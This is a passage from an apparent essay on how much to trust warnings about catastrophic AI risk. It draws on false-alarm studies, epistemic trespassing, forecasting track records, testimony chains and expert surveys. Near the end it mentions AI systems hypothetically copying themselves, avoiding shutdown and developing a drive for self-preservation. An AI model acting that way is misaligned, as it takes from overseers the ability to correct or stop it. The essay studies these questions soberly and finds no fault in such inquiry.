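Readers objected that some listeners, especially those with unusual views themselves, pay more attention to a person with an unorthodox opinion, and that people who try to look normal may start adjusting what they believe as well as what they say. One reader, already anxious about being disliked, felt that, by this reasoning, every odd habit harmed the movement. Hurford answered that the advice concerned advocacy and that people can earn points as well as spend them, which abandons the title's claim of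 a "set amount". In 2022 Hurford wrote that people had taken the essay too seriously and that it might have done more harm than good. By then the movement had enough standing to be weird, and its weirdness had helped draw attention to neglected subjects such as AI risk.

### What false alarms do to trust

The boy who cried wolf lost his credibility by giving repeated false warnings. Tornado warnings are a good place to look for the same effect, because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms and the authorities count them.

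Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning in their area and asked what they had done. People were less likely to protect themselves in counties where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. Where that share was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18 per cent lower (coefficient −0.020 per percentage point, p = 0.003), and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39 per cent lower.

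The economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter had already found a similar pattern in deaths, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. They compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm ratio increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent.

The reason for this is less clear. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, 65 per cent of people rated the frequency of local false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half of all warnings were false. Once the researchers allowed for other factors, the actual false alarm ratio did not predict people's estimates of it, and those estimates did not predict what people did. If residents hadn't noticed the false alarms, it is odd that the alarms made them complacent. Residents may have learned from the alarms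 without being able to report it, or the counties may have differed in some other way. The researchers urged significant caution about the result.

A larger study did not find the effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four surveys with 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. On average, about 88 per cent of the warnings in their counties had been false, but residents estimated 39 per cent, and the actual and estimated rates were not correlated. The actual rate did not predict whether people had protected themselves. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, slightly more likely to have done so.

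Lim and colleagues also asked how people would respond after a false alarm. Fifty-eight per cent agreed that they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 44 per cent agreed that they would be more critical of it, so some agreed with both. Respondents mostly reported feeling relief and gratitude when no tornado came, and no more anger than during the warning. These are people's predictions about themselves, so they are weaker evidence than a record of what people did.

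Even where false alarms matter, people may respond by checking before they act. In Carnation, where a siren has gone off falsely many times, a resident told Nautilus that hearing it again would give her a rush of panic, but she would wait to find out whether it was real. Waiting could be fatal in a flood or a tornado, but when a danger may be years away, a sensible listener should check anyway.

People also don't treat every false alarm as a failure. Some people whom Trainor and colleagues questioned thought a warning could be justified even though nothing happened, and those who trusted their local forecasters believed false alarms were rarer. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) advises agencies that openness can reduce scepticism. Forecasters can also issue fewer warnings, but then they will miss more storms.

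### Whether AI warners have cried wolf

In late 2024 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, said that people who warn about AI had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems and the world did not end. Defenders of the warnings ask which predictions have failed. Two of the best-known public statements of 2023, the letter calling for a six-month pause and the one-sentence statement about extinction, gave no date for a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent scientists to warn about AI, said in 2023 that AI more intelligent than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proved wrong before 2043.

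When someone asked on Twitter for specific predictions of catastrophe that had proved false, no one produced a clear example from a leading figure, although the request mostly reached people who took the danger seriously. The replies did include proposals for strict rules on systems that now look harmless, and a report that a small protest group had once said any model above a fairly low level of computing power risked causing extinction. People can propose regulating a system without predicting that it will kill anyone. But someone who hears experts call for emergency measures, and then sees nothing happen, may reasonably feel that the experts raised an alarm.

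More recent warnings have included dates. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, described AI passing human ability in 2027. One author later said that he had expected it that soon, and that he had since moved his even-odds date to the end of 2028. Many others who expect such AI fairly soon think 2032 to 2037 is more likely. Some critics have asked people who predict early dates to reconsider their forecasts if life is still normal in 2028. Others reply that this would be too soon to judge most of the forecasts people have made.

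A missed date should do little damage to the credibility of a forecaster who gave it a modest probability, but should destroy the credibility of one who was certain. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2028, and a sceptic gives it 2 per cent. If it doesn't arrive, the odds should shift towards the sceptic by a factor of 0.98 / 0.50, or about one bit, because the sceptic gave that outcome 98 per cent and the forecaster gave it 50. A forecaster who had said 10 per cent would lose only about an eighth of a bit. If superintelligence does arrive, the odds should shift towards the first forecaster by a factor of 25, or 4.6 bits.

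It should do even less damage to the claim that superintelligence would be dangerous, since a person who misjudges when something will arrive can still be right about what it will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to give dates, which avoids false alarms but leaves listeners with one less way to check his judgment.

Listeners rarely judge each forecaster on his own record. They remember the earliest and most vivid predicted date and hold it against everyone who gives a similar warning, including those who disagreed with it at the time. A cautious speaker can therefore lose credibility because of other people's forecasts, however careful he is with his own.

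### The case for speaking bluntly

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, thinks that people who hold back to protect their credibility are losing it. His *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) mainly argues that listeners notice how a person speaks as well as what he says. They will treat the belief that AI may kill everyone as shameful if he seems ashamed of it, and they will conclude that the danger is mild if he asks for something mild.

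Soares's example is SB 1047, a California bill that he describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Soares asks why the bill's supporters would have asked for paperwork if they really thought everyone might die. He thinks people sense this mismatch and find it "fishy". He also thinks that someone who talks to politicians only about AI-assisted bioweapons this year will exasperate them if he returns next year to say that everyone is on track to die.

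A listener who hears a mild request should lower her estimate of how worried the speaker is, because people who think the danger is mild are more likely to make mild requests. But people also make them when they think nothing stronger would pass, and a listener who knows how politics works will allow for that.

Soares offers the early response to his book as evidence that bluntness works. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. People they reached through distant personal connections, including the economist Ben Bernanke, also responded well. Soares also describes a dinner where the boldest thing the other guests managed to tell an elected official was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping people out, perhaps starting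 within three years, was a bigger worry.

Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective. Famous people whom the two men emailed without an introduction seldom answered, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Those who agreed to read a book about extinction were probably more receptive than average, and they had a whole book of argument to consider, unlike a friend at dinner. Nobody gave a more timid book to a comparable group. Some members of Congress praised the extinction book privately but would not do so in public, which suggests that they, at least, thought the subject could still harm them.

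The fate of SB 1047 doesn't settle the matter either. A friend of Soares who helped draft the bill thought it was slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have passed. Soares took politicians' complaints about burdening a new industry as a sign that they had never heard the real concern. He admits that he and his friend each interpreted the same events to fit what they already believed. In the discussion under the essay, a critic argued that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and that politicians had become more receptive mainly because AI had improved. Soares recalled thinking at the time that a blunter bill was less likely to pass but would do more for public debate, though he warned that this could be hindsight.

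Another objection was that people get annoyed when someone treats a contentious claim as obvious. Soares answered that he meant plain content, not an arrogant manner, and that nobody should pretend to be more certain than they are. With that qualification, his advice is compatible with much of Hurford's, since a person can wear a suit and keep quiet about cryonics and open borders while still saying exactly what they think about AI.

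Understating a risk also limits how far an expert can move a listener, however much she trusts him. In the earlier averaging example, an expert who said 20 per cent moved a listener's estimate from 1 to 6.7 per cent. If he believes 20 but says 5 to sound moderate, she moves only to 2.2 per cent if she still gives his view a weight of 30 per cent, and only to 5 if she trusts him completely. With the weight at 30 per cent, the milder figure would move her further only if hearing "20 per cent" would make her cut that weight to below about 6 per cent.

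## What trust in a technical friend covers and how it weakens when passed on

People seldom trust anyone about everything. You may trust a friend with your laptop but not with your tax return. Philosophers therefore usually treat trust as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B about X. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Russell Hardin wrote of trusting someone to do something, Annette Baier of trusting someone with something we value, and more recent philosophers of trusting someone in a domain. A speaker's domain of trust is the range of matters on which a given listener trusts him.

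Trusting someone about X means relying on him to be competent at X and willing to do it. Most philosophers think trust involves more than reliance, because we can rely on an alarm clock without trusting it. A clock that breaks can disappoint us, but it can't betray us as a friend can. Katherine Hawley describes trust as reliance "plus some extra factor", and philosophers disagree about what the factor is. Baier ties it to goodwill. Disbelief may hurt because the speaker thinks his friend doubts his honesty or goodwill, when she doubts only his competence on this one subject.

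Some philosophers reject the three-place account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* mentions Karen Jones, who thinks it leaves out a basic kind of trust that terror can destroy. But a listener who doubts a friend's forecast over dinner presumably still trusts her friend in that basic way.

People can easily overestimate how much a good record covers, even within one trade. The philosopher Neil Levy points out in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) that if your new brake pads work well, you have evidence that your mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Your friend's record probably consists largely of repairs whose results you could see, whereas a warning about AI is more like advice to replace a part that still works.

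### Which parts of the claim an engineer knows about

The claim of extreme AI risk depends on how AI systems work, how fast they will improve, how companies and governments will react, and whether people will lose control of them. According to *Too humble for words*, expert judgment is most reliable in fields where events quickly expose wrong predictions and researchers can isolate causes. The table applies this test to each part of the claim.

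| Part of the claim | What a software engineer is likely to know | What else the question requires | How soon mistakes show |
|---|---|---|---|
| How systems work | How programs run and fail | Research on trained systems, whose behaviour nobody wrote line by line | Often within days |
| How fast they will improve | How useful AI is in his own job | Trends in computing power, spending and research | Within months or years |
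| How institutions will react | How deadlines affect safety in his own company | Politics, economics and law | Over years, with disputed causes |
| Whether control will fail | How software gets round its designers' intentions | Evidence about systems more capable than any yet built | Perhaps only when it is too late |

An engineer's competence covers part of the top row and very little of the bottom one. A researcher who trains large AI systems knows far more about the first two rows, but may know no more than a well-read lawyer about the third. Someone who says "I trust him on computers, but not on this" may be right. But she would be trusting him too little if she also dismissed what he says about how often software behaves in ways its makers did not intend, because he has seen that happen.

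### Epistemic trespassing

The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds, but medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it did neither. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) uses Pauling as an example of an expert who passes judgment in a field where he lacks competence. Ballantyne defines an expert as someone who has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence.

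Many questions belong to several fields. To find out what killed the dinosaurs, people need evidence from palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Ballantyne calls such questions hybridized, and thinks that an expert from one field who answers them confidently is usually trespassing on other fields. The extreme AI risk claim clearly raises such a question.

Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer, and an engineer who warns about AI could use any of them. He could say that the other fields have nothing relevant to add, perhaps because a superintelligent system would defeat any government whatever its politics. He could also say that the technical evidence is enough to settle the matter, or that his skills carry over because he has spent his life reasoning about complicated systems.

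Ballantyne thinks people can seldom justify these defences. Outsiders often dismiss fields they don't understand, and if one field's evidence were conclusive, it would be odd that the debate continued. Experiments suggest that skills carry over best between similar tasks. In one, schoolboys in Cincinnati fired BB guns at an underwater target. When the experimenters changed its depth, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than the others. But people also apply skills to problems they don't fit. Researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, and about three-quarters gave a number. Ballantyne compares the trespasser to a classical pianist who claims to play jazz without having studied it, a claim we should test by asking him to play.

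The same argument applies to people who reject the warning. Being confident that institutions will respond in time, or that engineers will keep control, also requires evidence from several fields. So an economist who puts the risk at 0.001 per cent may be trespassing as much as an engineer who puts it at 50 per cent. Ballantyne advises people to learn the other field or be less confident, and being less confident does not necessarily mean lowering the probability estimate.

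A listener who tries to choose the best expert faces the same problem. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested comparing how well the experts argue, who agrees with them, what qualified people think of them, what interests they have, and how often they have been right. Levy replies that each comparison takes expertise. For example, a practised debater may out-argue a better scientist, and only someone who knows the field can tell whether its members agree for good reasons. He thinks that in practice people use these comparisons to extend trust they already have. Whether they trust a professor at a well-known university, for instance, depends on whether they already trust such universities.

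Ballantyne's critics doubt that trespassing is always a fault. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to draw the boundaries. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers can appeal to relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but must know when to defer and to whom. Ballantyne himself suspects that people must trespass to answer most important questions, and recommends doing it with colleagues from the other fields.

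DiPaolo (2021) argues in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* that trespassing is wrong because it abuses an expert's authority over people who can't easily check what he says. On that view, much depends on how the friend words his warning. If he says "as an engineer, I can tell you that governments won't act in time", he is using his standing in one field to support a claim in another. He would do better to make a conditional claim, such as "if governments don't act, present testing methods won't show whether a very capable system is safe". Ballantyne counts such claims as part of an expert's own field.

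### Who has forecast AI progress well

A track record is the best evidence that someone's skill carries over to forecasting, and forecasts of AI progress now have one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from Todd himself, AI experts, the public, and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events.

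| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in skilled human time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
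| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effects on GDP and employment | No large effects yet (most forecasters) | No large effects yet |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months took between six and eighteen. Their record still counts as evidence, even though they have something to gain from such forecasts.

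People who know how AI systems work can still forecast their progress badly. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to formally validate the result. By October, it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a famous problem of this kind by the end of 2027.

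Todd scored his own forecasts, and he had a stake in the answer because he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. People have also forecast more accurately over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. For simple tasks on a computer, the median forecast was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6. The largest error was on a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

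The evidence on whether experts in a field beat general forecasters is mixed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated AI's test scores by the widest margins. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' were still too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 contest in which 169 people forecast a wider range of subjects, including nuclear weapons and renewable energy as well as AI. There, experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the 38 questions with known answers.

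A listener who learns that her friend foresaw the recent progress should therefore trust him more about the speed of AI. She has less reason to trust him more about its consequences, since many people who underestimated the technology were right that the economy would carry on much as before. Nobody has a record of forecasting whether people will lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, raises a similar problem with AI forecasters. They now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but researchers still need to learn how that success declines on unusual ones, such as what would happen if some other event occurred first.

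### The argument over deferring to Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky has probably spent longer thinking about AI risk than anyone else, and by 2022 he was writing as if catastrophe were almost certain. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who takes the danger seriously but put the chance of catastrophe this century in the low to middle single digits of percent, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that many people were giving Yudkowsky's opinion too much weight. He thought they should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is clever and has thought about the subject for a long time.

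His reason was Yudkowsky's record. At about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular machines would arrive by 2010 and thought they would probably lead to human extinction unless superintelligence came first. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate, he imagined a few programmers in a basement using some deep insights to build such a system with little computing power. Since then, progress has taken enormous amounts of computing power and data.

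Garfinkel admitted that he had picked unfavourable examples and that a full review of Yudkowsky's record would look better. He also thought there was about an even chance that he would have to correct something. Still, the examples bear on Yudkowsky's false-report rate, because one was an earlier prediction of doom.

One AI safety researcher replied that a mixed record should be expected from anyone thinking about something new. Most people with cleaner records, the researcher argued, had never made a big claim, often because they had not seen the problem. The researcher agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted people to correct for that and then take his general outlook seriously, instead of averaging his answers to separate questions with everyone else's.

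The critic gave a calculation. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90 per cent sure of the ideas behind his research, and other researchers give them 10 per cent. Halve his figure to allow for overconfidence, give the result a weight of 30 per cent, and the combined probability is

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205.

This makes his research about twice as promising as it looks to the others. The critic thought a factor of two would seldom change a funding decision, and that it mattered more whether someone had noticed the right considerations.

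Another researcher disagreed, because some decisions depend heavily on the number. If AI is 99.99 per cent certain to kill everyone, preventing extinction from engineered diseases matters only in the one case in 10,000 where humanity survives AI. If the risk from AI is below 50 per cent, that work keeps more than half its value.

Garfinkel replied to the critic that Yudkowsky could be an unusually original thinker without his probabilities deserving unusual weight. The same distinction is useful when listening to a worried friend. If the friend has a history of noticing important things early, his listener has a good reason to spend an evening on his argument. Before adopting his estimate of 30 per cent, she would want to know whether things he calls 30 per cent likely happen about 30 per cent of the time.

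### When the warning comes second-hand

Most people who warn their friends about AI did not work out the danger for themselves. They read about it or heard it from someone they trust. Suppose an expert is right nine times in ten about whether a danger is real, and a friend correctly reports the expert's view nine times in ten. If their errors are independent, what the friend tells you is true when both are right, or when both are wrong and the friend's error reverses the expert's:

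0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

With n people in the chain, the probability is (1 + 0.8ⁿ) / 2. The table shows the results for a listener with a prior of 10 per cent.

| People in the chain | Chance that the report is correct | Likelihood ratio | Listener's probability after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 4.6 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.756 | 3.1 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.554 | 1.2 | 12% |

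Everyone in the chain is honest and fairly accurate, yet after ten people the warning is worth almost nothing.

The calculation assumes that people are as likely to turn a warning into reassurance as reassurance into a warning. But suppose your friend never garbles a warning, and picks up a similar one elsewhere half the time when the expert gives none. You would then hear a warning 95 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 55 per cent of the time if it were not, so the ratio would fall from 9 to 1.7. Even with an infallible expert, the ratio could not exceed 2, because your friend is only twice as likely to pass on a warning when the expert has given one as when the expert has not.

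Trust can also fail to carry over even when everyone repeats the message accurately. If you trust your friend about laptops and he trusts an expert about AI, it doesn't follow that you should trust the expert, because choosing experts is a different skill from repairing laptops. You would need to trust your friend's judgment about whom to believe on AI, and you may never have seen him use it. If he has judged well before, for example by finding a good doctor or ignoring a fashionable investment that later collapsed, that is some evidence, though from rather distant subjects.

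### Ten friends who read the same author

Several independent witnesses can make even a very improbable claim believable. But if ten friends give a listener the same warning and they all got it from one author, they are mostly telling her what that author thinks.

Suppose ten friends rely on the same author, who is right nine times in ten, and each friend independently reports the author's view correctly nine times in ten. The first friend's warning has a likelihood ratio of 4.6. A second friend who agrees raises the total to 8.1, because the listener is now fairly sure that the first did not misreport the author. All ten raise it only to 9, the same as if she had read the author herself. If each friend had relied on a different author, and the authors had reached their views independently, the ratio would have been almost 4 million.

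Garfinkel worried about "deference cascades", in which people take a belief from others who themselves took it from someone else. His critic pointed out that a speaker's stated probability may already include other people's opinions. If ten people have each moved towards the same well-known person's estimate, a listener who averages their answers counts that estimate ten times. It would help if speakers gave two probabilities, one based only on their own reasoning and one that also allows for what others think.

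Friends who have checked the author's argument add more evidence. Suppose a friend would accept the argument 90 per cent of the time if the author were right and 50 per cent of the time if the author were wrong. His agreement then multiplies the odds that the author is right by 1.8. Ten such friends would multiply the odds by about 357 if their chances of finding a mistake were independent, but friends with similar educations will tend to miss the same mistakes.

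A doubter should be careful about dismissing a whole group because its members read the same blogs. Levy notes that scientists constantly depend on one another. A biologist relies on the theory of evolution without having tested most of it, and that doesn't make biology worthless. An outsider would need to know the field well to judge whether a group depends too much on a few people. Ten doubters who have all read the same article about past panics don't have ten independent opinions either.

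### Knowledge and understanding

In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey argues that a speaker can pass on knowledge without having it, which many philosophers have denied. She imagines a teacher who rejects evolution for religious reasons but teaches it accurately because it is her job. The pupils come to know that humans evolved from earlier species, although the teacher does not believe it. Lackey concludes that we learn from what people say, and that a reliable statement can be enough even if the speaker doesn't believe it.

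If Lackey is right, a friend who accurately repeats a warning may be a good source even if he has never made up his mind about it. But the pupils in her example learn something that biologists know, whereas it is doubtful that anyone knows the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20 per cent. The easiest thing for a listener to learn through a chain of friends is that a certain expert believes this.

Understanding seems harder to pass on. In an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a child's house burns down and the child's father says that faulty wiring caused the fire. The child now knows why the house burned down, but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Alison Hills argues that a person who understands why something is so can explain it in her own words and apply the explanation to similar cases, and that taking someone's word for it isn't enough to give her these abilities.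 Others reply that testimony can convey understanding to a listener who already knows enough. An electrician, for example, could understand how the fire started just from being told that faulty wiring caused it.

An expert who puts the risk at 30 per cent may have considered a dozen ways of controlling an AI and seen a problem with each. His confidence may come from understanding those problems, but his friend hears mainly the conclusion. When the friend repeats it and someone asks why people couldn't just switch the machine off, the friend may have no answer. The listener then has good reason to be less confident than the expert, even if the expert is right.

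She can ask for the argument, and if she understands it, she no longer has to take the conclusion entirely on trust. But an argument can seem clear to someone who has never heard a good objection to it. For example, in 2008 Yudkowsky could explain in detail why a small team might not need much computing power.

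## Experts who disagree and experts with something to gain

A listener who is unsure about her friend's warning can ask better-qualified people, but they disagree enormously. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize for his work on neural networks, puts it below 1 per cent.

Goldman (2001) argued in *Experts* that someone who can't judge a subject herself may still have good reason to trust one expert over another. The five kinds of evidence he suggested are the experts' arguments, supporters, credentials, interests and track records. Levy's objection that a novice lacks the expertise to use this evidence applies more to some kinds than to others.

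### Arguments, credentials and records

Much of an expert's argument is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether it is true. But she can watch how two experts respond to each other's objections. If one answers every objection and the other leaves most unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if she can't check his answers. Goldman puts less weight on quick and fluent replies, because coaching can produce them.

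People can judge some exchanges about AI without special knowledge. In The Obsolete Newsletter, the journalist Garrison Lovely quotes a 2023 exchange between a *New Yorker* writer and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The writer suggested that an autonomous robot poses risks that a microwave oven does not, and Huang answered, "All it's doing is processing data." This misses the point, since a robot that hurt people would also be processing data. But it is a reason to doubt only Huang, since other sceptics may have better answers.

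Credentials are less help in deciding which expert to believe. Geoffrey Hinton has a Nobel Prize and shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives his estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 50 per cent. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because the people who award them agree that the candidate has mastered what they consider the basic facts and methods. A prize for neural networks therefore shows what other computer scientists think of the winner's work on them, but no one awards a prize for judging whether humanity will lose control of them.

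Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which expert to trust, because anyone may later be able to check a prediction that only experts can assess today. His example is an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Most people can't tell now whether it will happen, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether it does. A listener can already use track records to judge forecasters on the speed of AI progress, but no one has a track record of predicting loss of control.

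### Counting researchers

Counting experts is useful only to the extent that they reached their opinions independently. Goldman would not want a novice to side with creationists just because they outnumbered evolutionary biologists. With AI, the count also depends heavily on what the researchers were asked.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports one of the largest surveys, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. The 1,321 researchers asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, so some gave far higher figures than most. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers, depending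 on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

Who chooses to answer can matter a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a similar question put to the audience before a Harvard event on the subject. The median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. Slightly different wording and a gap of more than two years may explain some of the difference, but people who are worried about AI are also more likely to attend such an event.

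Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of its questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction. If many unworried researchers also declined, the results would exaggerate the field's concern. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, that 15 per cent of those invited took part, and that about 95 per cent of people who answered any question reached the end. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent.

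That is good evidence that enthusiasts did not create the 5 per cent figure. But it also means many answers came from people who had barely considered the question, and some of them may have written "5 per cent" to mean they couldn't rule out catastrophe.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the summer of 2024 that asked 4,260 researchers who had published on AI, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 per cent of answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse and misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology.

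The two surveys are compatible, because a person's greatest worry need not be the worst thing that could happen. Someone who puts extinction at 5 per cent and is certain that criminals will use AI for fraud may well name fraud as their greatest worry. The 3.4 per cent also leaves out related worries, such as controlling AI, superintelligence, human disempowerment or safety in general. Adding all of these gives at most 12 per cent. The reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysis used answers from only about 4 per cent of the 99,516 people contacted.

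### Whether sceptical experts are uninformed

People who warn about AI sometimes suspect that unworried experts have never studied the arguments. Field (2025) found some support for this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 people with training or experience in the field took part. Of these, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent thought such risks were generally overstated.

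Field also asked the experts how well they knew certain ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that systems with very different goals tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Another idea was scalable oversight, or ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those familiar with it, 15 per cent thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

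Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. But the scepticism could easily cause the unfamiliarity, since people are more likely to read about a danger they find plausible. Believers in astrology know more astrological terms than most astronomers do, but that isn't evidence that astronomers would change their minds if they learned the terms. About 9 per cent of Field's respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the study. They know these ideas because of their work, and many presumably chose that work because they were already worried.

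The correlation is also weak. Squared, it means that familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinions about whether the risks are overstated. Half the respondents expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, although most hardly knew the theory that predicts it. When Field gave people a short passage to read, their opinions changed little, whether or not it warned of danger. But only 87 people reached this stage, divided among four passages, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

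In the 2023 survey, researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as the rest, which suggests that ignorance doesn't make researchers complacent. A better test would be to have sceptics study the arguments for weeks and see whether they changed their minds.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran something close to this test in April and May 2023, after its 2022 tournament, which rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, experts in the tournament gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, while superforecasters gave 1 per cent. The two groups have since done about equally well on the questions whose answers are now known, so a listener can't use their records to choose between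 the two figures.

For the new project, the institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all experts in relevant subjects, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for the sources of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

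The median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 per cent at the start and 20 per cent at the end. The median sceptic's estimate went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Outside events caused part of this small change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

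By then each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance doesn't explain the remaining disagreement. Both groups also expected powerful AI, giving about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 it would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. But when the institute asked when AI would have as much power over humans as humans have over other species, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

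The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried participants started from a different reference class, the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Eight weeks of debate gave neither side much reason to abandon its starting point.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about one point. The expected change is small because each person has already allowed for the answer she expects. Someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent might go down to 6.2 per cent after good news that she thinks has a one in five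 chance, and up to 29.7 per cent otherwise. Her average future estimate, weighted by those chances, is still 25 per cent.

The institute deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly, so the result doesn't show how an undecided listener would respond to the same arguments. The definition of catastrophe was also narrow, covering extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, but not a future in which billions of people live comfortably under machines they can't control. When the institute asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. Many sceptics also considered their own low estimates for this century worryingly high.

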